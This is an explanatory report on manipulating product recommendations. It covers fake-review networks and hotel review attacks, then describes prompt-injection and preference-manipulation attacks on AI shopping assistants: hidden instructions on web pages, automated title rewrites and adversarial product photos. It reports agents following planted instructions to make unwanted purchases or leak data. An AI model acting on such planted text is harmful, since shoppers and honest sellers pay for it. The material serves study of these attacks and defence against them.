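Paid reviewers often work for several sellers, which leaves a pattern that is hard to disguise. A popular kettle may have thousands of reviewers scattered among Amazon's millions of customers. But sellers who recruit on Facebook draw on a much smaller group, so the same people review one seller's humidifier, another's shaver and a third's vacuum sealer.

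*Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) uses this pattern to look for products whose sellers had bought reviews. It links two products in a network if they share a reviewer, then calculates four measures of each product's position in the network. The most useful is the clustering coefficient, which is the proportion of pairs of a product's neighbours that also share reviewers. The second most useful is eigenvector centrality, which is high when a product shares many reviewers with other well-connected products.

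The researchers used the roughly 1,500 products from the Facebook groups as known buyers of fake reviews and 2,714 competing products for comparison. They trained a classifier on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest. In the table, AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen buyer higher than a randomly chosen non-buyer.

| Information used | AUC | Accuracy | Buyers caught | Non-buyers cleared |
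|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.890 | 82.1% | 79.7% | 83.9% |
| Ratings, timing and other review data | 0.874 | 81.1% | 74.8% | 85.8% |
| Review text | 0.857 | 77.0% | 55.9% | 92.9% |
| Images | 0.592 | 59.9% | 34.3% | 79.2% |
| All of these | 0.932 | 86.0% | 83.2% | 88.1% |

The network did only slightly better than ratings and timing. Its main advantage is that it would be expensive for a seller to change. A reviewer can easily reword a review or post it later, but a seller who wanted to avoid sharing reviewers with other buyers of fake reviews would have to find people outside that market.

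The classifiers' flags would be less reliable on a site where few sellers cheat, for the same reason that the DePaul detectors could flag more honest users than fake ones. Sellers had bought reviews for roughly four in ten of the test products. If the share were only 5%, about 73% of the products flagged by the best classifier would be false positives. Sellers of some comparison products may also have bought reviews through channels that the researchers didn't see.

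A site can look for these clusters without a list of known fake-review buyers. The researchers sorted about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 groups using network measures and other review data. Two groups, with 3.4% of the products, contained about 70% of those the trained classifier labeled as buyers. This test is partly circular, since the classifier used much of the same data.

He et al. advise Amazon to move suspected products down the search results instead of banning their sellers. If the classifier was wrong, a ban would do more harm than a demotion. Bans would also encourage a new kind of nuke attack, in which a seller buys fake five-star reviews for a competitor to get it banned.

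People outside Amazon can use the method too. In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) used only public data and recovered 92.2% of the recruited reviewers they had identified independently. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews the method found, 87 were for products that had appeared in Facebook recruiting groups. When they applied the method to a large collection of Amazon reviews from 2023, they found that about one in eight verified five-star reviews came from a group of products and reviewers that looked like a recruitment campaign. Some of these reviews may be genuine, because the products also have honest customers.

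The company behind an outside assistant could therefore check for paid reviewers without Amazon's private records. But it would have to collect reviews of many products in advance, since the pattern doesn't show on a single product page.

### Negative reviews of competitors

Sherry He and colleagues saw sellers buying only positive reviews. Their cost calculation helps explain why. To get a one-star review of a rival's $25 product, a seller would have to pay the reviewer $27.37 and would get nothing back from Amazon, while the rival would gain a sale. Customers put off by the review might then buy from any of a dozen other competitors. The study may also have missed sellers who attack their rivals, because it observed Facebook groups for recruiting customers, which those sellers may not use.

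Hotels have a stronger reason to nuke a competitor, because a traveller who rejects one hotel may well choose the one next door. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier looked for signs of this in *Promotional Reviews* (2014), using reviews of 2,931 American hotels. They compared TripAdvisor, where anyone could post a review, with Expedia, which accepted reviews only from people who had booked the hotel through the site in the previous six months. A fake review was therefore much cheaper to post on TripAdvisor.

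For each hotel, the researchers calculated the share of one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor and subtracted the share on Expedia, rather than trying to identify individual fakes. They then tested whether this gap was wider for hotels with another hotel within half a kilometre. They did the same with five-star reviews to look for signs of self-promotion. They expected the most cheating from independent hotels with owners who had few hotels, because a company that owns many hotels risks the reputation of all of them if one is caught.

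The results matched these expectations. The gap in negative reviews was 4.7 percentage points wider for hotels with an independent, small-owner hotel nearby than for isolated hotels. For a typical hotel with 120 TripAdvisor reviews, this means about six extra negative reviews, on top of an average of 30. An independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more five-star reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner, where the average was 37.

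TripAdvisor users may like independent hotels more than Expedia users do, which would explain some of the extra praise. That preference would less easily explain why they would also dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door. The estimates compare the hotels with the most and the least reason to cheat, so they don't show how many TripAdvisor reviews were fake overall. According to PhocusWire's *TripAdvisor responds to a provocative study of bogus online reviews*, the researchers judged positive manipulation to be somewhat more common than negative, but of a similar order of magnitude.

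Push attacks thus seem far more common than nuke attacks on Amazon, but only slightly more common among hotels. The difference probably comes from the cost of posting and the number of competitors who would benefit. For sellers who write web pages to influence an assistant, criticising a rival costs no more than praising their own product. They would have the most reason to criticise rivals in markets where the assistant usually chooses between two or three similar products.

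### Telling generated reviews from real ones

A seller can now have a language model write fake reviews, but still needs an account that can post them. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, tested whether readers can recognise such reviews. They took 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had ChatGPT o1 write 25 fake ones. They told the model to vary the length, use casual language and include occasional spelling mistakes.

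Each of 288 British adults labelled all 50 reviews as real or fake. They were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as chance. They recognised 65.8% of the real reviews but only 35.8% of the generated ones. Participants who felt more confident were no more accurate.

Seven leading language models of March 2025 each judged the same reviews three times. None did better than chance, and the weakest were right about 35% to 38% of the time. Together, the models identified 9% of the generated reviews. Grok-3 labelled every review real, and ChatGPT o1 almost never identified its own reviews as generated.

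People distrusted glowing reviews, so they often rejected real praise and accepted fake criticism. A generated one-star review of a competitor would have been especially likely to fool them. The models instead tended to treat longer reviews as real, which a seller could exploit by generating more detailed ones.

The experiment used only 50 reviews, and newer models may do better. A detector trained for the task might also succeed where a general-purpose model doesn't, although Meng and colleagues cite evidence that such detectors can fail when the model that wrote the text is unknown. Detection is hardest when a reader has only one review to judge. The text classifier in the Amazon network study was right 77% of the time, but it combined all of a product's reviews and looked for human-written fakes.

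Recognising AI writing wouldn't solve the problem, because an honest customer may use a language model to tidy up a real opinion and a reviewer from a Facebook group may write a dishonest one by hand. Meng and colleagues recommend relying on proof of purchase instead of the text. This would stop someone from posting thousands of generated reviews for free, but the Facebook sellers already got round it by refunding the purchase.

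### The law and the market in 2026

A US Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans businesses from writing, buying or selling fake reviews, including AI-generated ones. It also bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, which covers the deals in the Facebook groups. Businesses that knowingly break the rule face civil penalties. The commission had already brought cases over fake reviews under older law, including one in 2019 against a company that bought Amazon reviews for a weight-loss supplement.

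Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act banned fake reviews from April 2025. It also requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to keep fake ones off their sites. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first.

The market for fake reviews has survived these measures. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), an October report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes sellers who still recruit reviewers through Facebook in exchange for free products or commissions. Specialised websites also sell reviews written by people or posted by bots, and the brokers keep adapting to new detection methods. The trade extends beyond Amazon to Google reviews of local businesses, including some Canadian professional practices.

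Osborne argues that teaching consumers to spot fake reviews does little good, which fits the results of Meng and colleagues' experiment. Osborne instead calls for penalties, such as lower search positions and public warnings, and for new duties on the social media companies that host the recruiting groups. Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating how Amazon markets its reviews and ratings, and whether the company has a business interest in leaving fake reviews online. The Bureau has made no finding against Amazon.

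## Instructions and rewritten text in product pages: the preference manipulation experiments

Posting a fake review on Amazon requires a customer account and usually a purchase. Sellers need neither to edit their own product pages, and an AI assistant that reads a page may act on whatever the seller has written there. Collaborative filtering doesn't have this weakness because it uses only ratings.

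*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2025) calls this kind of manipulation a preference manipulation attack. The attacker writes text on a web page or in a software tool's description that leads a language model to favour the attacker's product over its rivals.

### Invented cameras in a live search assistant

The ETH Zurich researchers put 50 pages for invented cameras, books and news stories on their own website. Some pages contained instructions to an AI assistant. Such instructions can be hidden from human visitors in tiny white type. The researchers then asked Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search assistant, to recommend a camera from a list that mixed invented models with real ones from established brands.

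Without an attack, Bing recommended the invented cameras 34.0% of the time and the real ones, from famous brands, 57.9% of the time. Adding instructions to an invented camera's page raised its rate to 59.4%, slightly above the rate for the real cameras, which stayed at 57.9%. The rates can add up to more than 100% because one answer may recommend several products.

When the list contained only invented cameras, the same kind of attack did make Bing recommend a rival less often. Bing had always recommended both of two comparable cameras. After the researchers added instructions to one camera's page, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. The added text therefore worked as both a push attack and a nuke attack.

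The instructions can also work from a page other than the seller's own. In a test with invented news sites, the researchers put them on an unrelated page that appeared in the same search results. These external attacks succeeded at most 25% of the time on Bing, compared with 95% to 100% for direct ones, but they are harder to trace. In 80% of the successful cases, Bing's answer didn't mention the page that contained the instructions, so a seller who benefited could plausibly deny involvement. The attack worked best when the instructions were on the last page the model read, whereas websites normally compete to appear first.

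Nestaas and colleagues also tested how Claude 3 and GPT-4 choose between software tools that supply news. An attack made one tool up to 7.2 times as likely to be chosen as its competitors. Simply praising the tool had no effect, but wildly exaggerated claims about it or its competitors worked, even without an instruction to choose it.

The dummy pages in the camera experiment ranked too low to appear in ordinary searches, so the researchers told the assistant to look for products on their website. A real seller would have to get its page found without that help, which is difficult. To test a page that assistants could find on their own, the researchers put a false statement on their laboratory's GitHub page, along with a claim that the page was the only reliable source about the laboratory. Three models available through the search service Perplexity repeated the false statement in all 23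 runs in which they read the page. However, few other pages describe the laboratory, whereas a page selling cameras has many competitors.

*Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) points out that several studies of product rankings took a similar shortcut by showing the model every candidate at once. In the paper's own setup, a search first retrieves a list of products and the model then picks three of them, so manipulative text can fail at the search stage, before the model reads it.

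The ETH researchers reported their findings to the affected companies in March 2024, and Microsoft added protections to Bing. The models they tested have since been replaced by newer ones, so the percentages they measured don't show how often such attacks succeed today.

### The sellers' prisoner's dilemma

If one seller can gain by planting instructions, its competitors can too. Nestaas and colleagues asked Bing and Perplexity to recommend a book from four competing pages and varied how many of them contained an attack. The table simplifies the result to two sellers.

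| | Rival doesn't attack | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller doesn't attack** | The assistant recommends both often | The assistant favours the rival |
| **Seller attacks** | The assistant favours the seller | The assistant recommends both less often than if neither had attacked |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each seller does better by attacking, whatever its rival does, but if both attack, both end up worse off than if neither had.

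In the test with two cameras, Bing already recommended both every time, so the attacker could gain only by getting the other camera left out. This would still help the seller, because most shoppers buy only one camera.

The dilemma was more severe with some models than with others. When Claude 3 Opus encountered several attacks, it often refused to recommend anything. With such a model, a seller who joins other attackers may only cause the assistant to stop recommending products.

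### Changing a few words in a title

Some recommender systems use a language model to compare the titles of products a customer has liked with the titles of products on sale. *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a seller could manipulate four such systems by changing only a product's title.

The experiments tested three ways of changing a product's text: adding positive words, having GPT-3.5 write a more attractive title, and running an automated search. The search replaced words with similar ones and kept the replacements that raised the recommender's score. The table shows the results for one recommender, RecFormer, on three sets of Amazon data. Exposure is the share of users who had the product in their top 50 recommendations.

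| Title | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.28% | 0.46% | 0.44% |
| Positive words added | 0.24% | 0.39% | 0.44% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 0.29% | 0.58% | 0.55% |
| Words replaced by automated search | 1.55% | 2.84% | 2.23% |

Titles meant to appeal to people gained little exposure or lost some. The automated search increased exposure five- or sixfold by changing three or four words on average. As in the MovieLens experiments, the overall quality of the recommendations barely changed, so an operator who monitored only quality would miss the attack.

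The researchers also compared title changes with four kinds of fake-account attack, including the random and bandwagon attacks. None of the four raised exposure by more than 4% in any of the three datasets, while title changes roughly quadrupled it. RecFormer relies on the text of titles, so fake ratings have little effect on its recommendations.

Changing a title is also easier in most respects, because the seller already controls it and doesn't need to create accounts or wait for the system to learn from false ratings. But the automated search needed about 84 to 104 queries per title, and each had to return the recommender's score, which a shop has no reason to show to sellers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that querying a large commercial system this way would be difficult.

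Practising on a different model would help only if the two were closely related. Altered titles worked on both TALLRec and CoLLM, which are built on the language model LLaMA. But titles designed for TALLRec reduced the exposure of sports products on RecFormer from 0.20% to 0.09%. This supports the prediction from the MovieLens experiments that a manipulation will often fail on another system and may help competitors.

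Popular products gained more from title changes, contrary to another prediction from those experiments, that products with few ratings are the easiest to push. In the beauty data, the automated search raised exposure by 2.4 percentage points for the 150 most popular products and by 1.5 points for the 150 least popular. A large number of honest ratings can dilute the effect of a fake rating but not that of a title change.

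As a defence, the researchers had GPT-3.5 correct suspicious titles before the recommender read them. This worked well against an attack that inserted typing errors, cutting the exposure of beauty products from 2.13% to 0.59%. It was much less effective against an attack that replaced words, cutting exposure only from 2.84% to 2.01%, because a title with an unusual synonym has no obvious error to correct.

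### Altered product photos

A seller can also manipulate an assistant that looks at product photos. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) made small changes to photos so that models would mistake one product for another.

A vision model converts a photo into a list of numbers that represents its content. The researchers adjusted the pixels of one product's photo until its numbers resembled those of a different product. In most of their tests, they changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, so people would still see the original product. They had no access to the inner workings of commercial models, so they designed the changes using publicly available vision models, but the altered photos also worked on the commercial ones.

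In one test, researchers showed six leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, photos of a $50 watch and a $440 Casio G-Shock. All six recommended the G-Shock. After the researchers altered the photo of the $50 watch so that it would resemble a $10,000 Rolex to the models, all six recommended the $50 watch instead.

They also tested ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, on a screenshot of Amazon search results for smartwatches. They replaced one product's photo with that of a toy watch made of candy, altered so that the model would mistake it for an Apple Watch. Atlas recommended that product and described it as "more premium" than the others.

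The same method can sabotage a competitor. All six models preferred an Apple Watch to a cheaper Samsung watch, but most switched to the Samsung after the researchers altered the Apple Watch's photo so that it resembled a candy watch to the models. A real seller would find this harder than promoting its own product, since it can't normally change the photos in a rival's listing. It might instead put the altered photo on a comparison page.

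These product tests are individual demonstrations and don't show how often such attacks would succeed in a shop. The attack is less effective on images with prominent text, because the models read the text. Details in a model's answer can also expose the attack. When Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues altered a photo of worn-out shoes with no visible brand, Grok recommended them but called them Air Jordans, which might alert an attentive shopper.

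### How current models handle planted instructions

Developers have made their models much more resistant to prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, resisted 99.79% of the company's automated attacks through third-party content, up from 96.23%.

The security firm Gray Swan ran a harder test that gave an attacker up to 15 attempts in each scenario. At least one attempt succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases against Astra, compared with 27.0% against OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Repeated attempts are a realistic threat because a seller can privately test many versions of a page before publishing one.

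Anthropic reports that, in its agent safety tests, Claude Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the attack success rate in a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. No attack succeeded against browser agents running Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios.

Safeguards outside the model can matter as much as the model itself. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* (2026) reports that 31.5% of attack attempts succeeded against a browser agent running Opus 4.8 without additional safeguards, and 0.5% succeeded with them. A company that builds a shopping agent on the same model without those safeguards may therefore be much less protected.

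An independent test of shopping agents found far higher success rates, but with older models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, tested two browser agents in a working replica of an online shop, running each on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They planted instructions only where an ordinary seller or reviewer could write, such as reviews and product information. The attacks succeeded between 41.67% and 68.59% of the time, depending on the agent and model.

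Attacks that harmed sellers, for example by distorting reviews, damaging their reputation or cancelling orders, succeeded most often. Attacks on shoppers, such as unwanted purchases and leaks of personal data, succeeded in about half of the runs, usually without disrupting the shopper's task. A shopper could therefore receive the product they asked for and not notice that the agent had also followed an attacker's instructions.

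These results can't be compared directly with the developers' figures, because Wang, Li and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5. In addition, the Gray Swan test that OpenAI reports measures whether planted text can make an agent take harmful actions, such as stealing data or making unauthorised payments. An agent might resist all of those attacks and still recommend a worse camera because of a misleading product page.

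### Persuasive or false text without instructions

Defences against prompt injection do little to stop a false claim that contains no instruction. Some train a model to prioritise the user's instructions over those in a web page, and others mark the user's instructions so that the model can tell them apart. A shopping assistant still has to use the page's information about a camera's weight or battery life, and neither method checks whether that information is true. These defences also don't apply to altered photos, which change what the model sees without giving it instructions.

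These defences do remove one of a seller's strongest options, since explicit instructions worked best on search assistants in the ETH experiments. But in some cases, addressing the assistant directly and praising the product was enough.

Attacks also worked better when their wording was similar to the shopper's request. The attacker's camera was then the only product mentioned in 36% of answers, compared with 0% to 9% otherwise. Search engines have long encouraged websites to use the words their visitors search for, so a filter that blocked all text resembling shoppers' requests would also penalise honest sellers. Nestaas and colleagues conclude that the line between legitimate optimisation and manipulation is unclear, and that enforcing a line might require checking whether persuasive claims are true.

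*GEO-Bench* (2026) tests attacks designed to pass such a filter. A language model writes a short addition to a product description, using persuasive claims but no instructions to the assistant. It then receives the product's resulting rank and writes another version. A second model, the auditor, classifies descriptions as meant to influence an AI system or to inform a buyer. The auditor receives only the description, so it may detect an awkward appeal to the assistant but has no independent evidence to check whether a guarantee is invented.

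## What a sales claim is worth to an AI shopper: the price-equivalent audit

Persuasive text can be as simple as a claim that a product is a best-seller. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026), Felix Buecheler, Gerardo Berbeglia and Mingyu Guo put a monetary value on such a claim by measuring how much more a product that carries it can cost before a model stops favouring that product.

### How the audit puts a price on a sentence

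The researchers wrote descriptions for six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines. Both products in a pair had the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications. They added one sentence to one product's description and asked a model which product it would recommend. The model could answer only "Left" or "Right".

They then priced the product with the added sentence 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18 or 26% above its twin. Each model judged each pair 24 times at each price. The sentence appeared equally often on each product and in each position, so a preference for the first product listed couldn't be mistaken for an effect of the sentence. Testing one sentence on one model took 6 pairs × 8 prices × 24 judgments = 1,152 trials, and the whole audit took 113,472.

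A sentence's price-equivalent is the smallest premium at which the model chooses the product no more than half the time:

$$\mathrm{PE} = \inf\{\,g : S(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\}$$

Here g is the premium and S(g) is the share of trials in which the model chooses the product with the sentence. S(g) usually crosses 50% between two tested premiums, so the researchers draw a straight line between them. If a model chooses the product 53% of the time at a premium of 12% and 33% of the time at 18%, the line crosses 50% at a premium of 12.9%.

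Telling GPT-4o that a pair of headphones was "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" had a price-equivalent of 12.9% (95% confidence interval 10.9% to 17.1%), or about $17 on a $130 product. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the headphones with this claim in all 144 trials.

This figure averages over six pairs that differed a lot. For the pair that actually cost $129.99, the price-equivalent was 10.0%, or $13. For a pair of wired studio headphones, GPT-4o favoured the product with the claim even when it cost 26% more.

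Even the lower figure would matter to a seller. The $25 product in the fake-review example earned $8 per sale. If a sales claim were worth 12.9% there too, the seller could charge about $3 more and still compete equally with an otherwise identical product that lacked the claim, without refunding any reviewers.

### What each claim was worth to GPT-4o

The table shows results for GPT-4o, the model on which the researchers ran the full set of tests. The choice rates are for headphones.

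| Added sentence | Choice rate at equal price | Price-equivalent, headphones | Price-equivalent, coffee machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 67% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 70% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| #1 best-selling model, over 100,000 customers | 100% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Recommended by audio experts (or coffee experts) | 100% | 19.8% | 21.6% |
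| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | 72% | 22.3% | Over 26% |
| A printed serial number on the housing | 99% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

GPT-4o chose the headphones with a printed serial number 99% of the time, although a serial number doesn't make headphones better. When two products are otherwise identical, almost any difference can decide the choice. If we only counted choices, the serial number would seem about as persuasive as the claim of 100,000 customers. In six of the headphone tests, GPT-4o chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time at equal prices, yet the price-equivalents of those sentences ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

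In one of those six tests, one product had the claim about 10,000 customers and the other had a neutral sentence of the same length. The claim was still worth 10.6%, so most of its effect came from its meaning rather than the extra words.

The jump between 1,000 and 10,000 customers is harder to interpret. In the researchers' sample prompt, both products already have 4,400 ratings, so a claim of over 1,000 customers adds almost nothing. The stronger claims also call the product a best-seller. GPT-4o may have responded to the new information or to the word "best-selling" rather than to a threshold between the two numbers.

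An expert endorsement worked only in the experts' own product category. When the researchers put "Recommended by audio experts" on a coffee machine, the endorsement's price-equivalent fell to 1.9%.

GPT-4o didn't respond to a change of number format, such as "25% of shoppers" instead of "1 in 4 shoppers". But it strongly favoured a product that 9 out of 10 buyers keep over one that 1 out of 10 buyers returns, even though the two descriptions mean the same thing. A real seller can't put the negative version in a rival's description, as this test did, so it should expect a smaller gain than 22.3%.

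A seller could also use the method to choose its claims. Buecheler and colleagues measured nine claims for each of five products, then retested the best. It was worth 13.3 percentage points more than the average of the nine. The effects of combined claims seemed to add up, though the test was too small to rule out moderate interactions.

### Differences between models

| Model | Chooses the dearer of two identical products at +10% | 10,000 customers | 100,000 customers | Expert endorsement | Few left in stock |
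|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 12.9% | 21.4% | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 10.4% | 14.0% | 8.4% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 1.8% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 0 or less |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 9.8% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 13.4% | 15.1% | 14.0% | 0.0% |
| Nova Micro | 44% | Over 110% | Over 110% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Jev | 0% | 2.0% | 15.4% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The first column of figures is needed to read the others. In a simple model of choice, a price-equivalent is the claim's pull divided by the model's sensitivity to price:

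$$\mathrm{PE} = \frac{\delta}{\lambda}$$

If one model is half as sensitive to price as another, the same pull (δ) gives it twice the price-equivalent. Amazon's Nova Micro hardly responds to price, so its enormous price-equivalents don't show that it is unusually easy to persuade.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o are about equally sensitive to price, but the claim of 10,000 customers was worth far less on Claude. Claude's resistance varied by pair. Its pooled figure is 1.8%, but the median for individual pairs is 10.0%, and at least one pair exceeded 26%. The stock warning backfired on Claude, which chose the product with the warning only 19% of the time at equal prices. As in the MovieLens experiments, a tactic that works on one system may fail or backfire on another.

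Jev, made by TypeSafe AI, returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. It mostly ignored sales claims weaker than a claim of 100,000 customers, and it never chose a coffee machine that audio experts recommended.

Product order also affected the choice. GPT-4o chose the first product in 56.3% of all headphone trials, and in about 65% when the added sentence was worth little. In a comparison of two identical products without any claim, being listed first was worth a price difference of 1.0% on GPT-4o, 14.0% on GPT-4o mini and at least 80% on Nova Micro. When GPT-4o received a screenshot instead of text and the prices were equal, it always chose the first product.

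### How far to trust the figures

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and several of the other models are also old, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Jev are from 2026. The audit covered only six pairs per category, and both categories are household electronics. Rewording the request to GPT-4o raised the value of the 10,000-customer claim from 10.2% to as much as 17.7%, but the order of the four popularity claims stayed the same, so the rankings are more reliable than the exact percentages.

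The choice is also artificial. A real assistant has to search, read reviews and compare many products that differ in quality, and it can go wrong at any of these steps. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that agents failed nearly half the time when Visa tested them on shopping tasks. Other experiments resemble real shopping more closely, with more products, real browsing or a correct answer.

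### Badges, ratings and position in a storefront

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop called ACES. An agent sees eight Amazon products in two rows of four and buys one. The researchers created 500 versions of the page for each of eight product types, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. They estimated how much each feature affected the choice.

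Their model uses the logarithm of price, so the price increase that cancels out a feature is

$$\text{premium} = e^{\beta/|\beta_{\text{price}}|} - 1$$

where β is the feature's estimated effect. For Claude Sonnet 4, the shop's "Overall Pick" badge has an effect of 1.060 and price has an effect of −1.623. The badge is therefore worth e^0.653 − 1, or 92% of the price.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
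|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| Average rating up by 0.1 stars | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

The largest figures are rough because they probably go beyond the price changes that the researchers tested. They also come from a different method, so they aren't directly comparable with the audit's percentages. Still, a tenth of a star had a large effect on all three models' choices. A seller who buys five-star reviews can thus influence an AI shopper through the average rating alone, even if the assistant never reads the reviews.

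The badge would be harder to fake, because the shop awards it. A "Sponsored" label slightly reduced a product's chances on all three models. A low-stock warning reduced them on Gemini and had no clear effect on the other two. In a Brown University thesis, Shulman likewise found that agents built on OpenAI's Operator framework mostly ignored scarcity banners. But signs of popularity could lead the same agents to buy the more expensive of two equally rated products.

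No position was best for every model. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the last two. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row raised the chance that Claude would select it from 4.5% to around 25%. Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced the bias, and replacing the page with a plain ranked list didn't remove it. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row to the top row, so a seller or shop that had adapted to the old version would have had to adapt again.

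Allouah and colleagues also had a language model rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

### Are models easier to influence than people?

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models with people in a test environment called ABxLab. An agent opened two product pages in a working copy of an online shop and put one product in the basket. The researchers inserted a sentence below one product's title, such as a claim that the product was a best-seller. They ran more than 80,000 trials and gave the same 1,500 choices to 30 people.

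When the products had their ordinary prices and ratings, the sentences made people 9.9 percentage points more likely to choose a product. The effect was 37.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 30.7 for GPT-4o and 13.4 for GPT-5. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people, but this holds better for ratings and prices than for the added sentences, which affected nine of the 17 models less than they affected people. Two of those nine chose mainly by position, so the sentences could have little effect on them.

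The sentences had much more effect when the products had equal ratings and prices. On GPT-5, the effect rose from 13.4 to 53.3 points. The most effective claim was that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site. A "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" offer came second, and the best-seller claim third.

Most models in these matched tests favoured the page they had opened second, but the models in the price-equivalent audit favoured the first. The direction of position bias seems to depend on the task as well as the model, so a seller can't assume being first always helps.

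A short description of the shopper could greatly change the sentences' effect. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers told agents that the user didn't trust expert recommendations. When told that the user valued such recommendations highly, the agents followed the sentence nearly every time and largely ignored price and ratings.

### False claims for worse products

If two products are identical, a shopper who follows a sales claim loses at most the price difference. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, tested a more harmful case with a benchmark called BiasRecBench. In its shopping test, one product meets all the shopper's requirements and the others each miss one. The researchers attached a false claim to one of the worse products.

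The claim that a product had sold more than 10,000 units in the past month misled every leading model tested. Gemini 3 Pro picked the right product 84.0% of the time without the claim and 55.5% of the time with it. DeepSeek-R1, the least affected, dropped from 89.5% to 71.0%. False association with a prestigious brand lowered the models' accuracy by 5.5 to 10 percentage points. Urgent sales language misled GPT-4o but had little effect on the other three.

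Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without manipulation varied from 72% to 94% between tests, so small differences in these results mean little, but the drop of 28.5 points is too large to dismiss. In the same shopping test, a planted instruction to choose the worse product didn't reduce Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy. A model that resists prompt injection can therefore still be misled by a false sales figure.

Warning GPT-4o in the prompt to watch for such biases reduced its loss from the sales claim to 8.5 points, down from 19.5. A larger difference in quality helped more. In a similar test on job applicants, false endorsements had almost no effect on GPT-4o when the weaker candidates missed two of the three requirements instead of one. Sellers whose products are nearly as good as the best one would therefore gain the most from false claims.

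Even an implausible offer can persuade an AI shopper. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (2026) had nine models do Christmas shopping in November, over a total of 6,156 runs, and offered them an obviously fake deal. They bought it in 37% of the runs. Claude Opus was the only model that never bought it. If each model had the same number of runs, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average.

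### When it is reasonable to believe a sales claim

It can be reasonable to believe a sales claim. If 10,000 people really chose a product, some of them probably compared it with alternatives, and a shopper who knows little about headphones can benefit from their judgment. Buecheler and colleagues treat the claims in their audit as true and don't say that a model is irrational to follow them. A price-equivalent measures what a claim is worth to the seller, and part of that value may come from useful information in the claim.

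The more often sellers lie, the less useful the information is. Suppose half of all products are good, and that 40% of good products but only 10% of bad ones have more than 10,000 customers. If every seller is honest, a product advertised as having more than 10,000 customers has an 80% chance of being good. Now suppose nobody checks, and a third of the sellers of bad products without that many customers make the claim anyway. Then 40% of bad products carry the claim too, and the chance that a product with the claim is good drops to 50%, the same as for a product picked at random.

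A careful shopper would stop paying extra for the claim at that point. A model that reads only the two descriptions cannot tell the honest market from the dishonest one, so its price-equivalent would be the same in both. Even a true sales count would not justify every effect in the audit. The two ways of describing the return rate give the same information, and a product's position gave no information because the researchers had balanced it.

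Sellers that use language models to write their listings may not all exaggerate. In *Toolflation* (2026), AI sellers rewrote descriptions of software tools for AI buyers. One of the five seller models produced final descriptions with several times as many unsupported claims as the originals, while those from the other four stayed close to the evidence. But if buying agents reward unsupported claims, sellers using the model that makes them could win sales from the rest.

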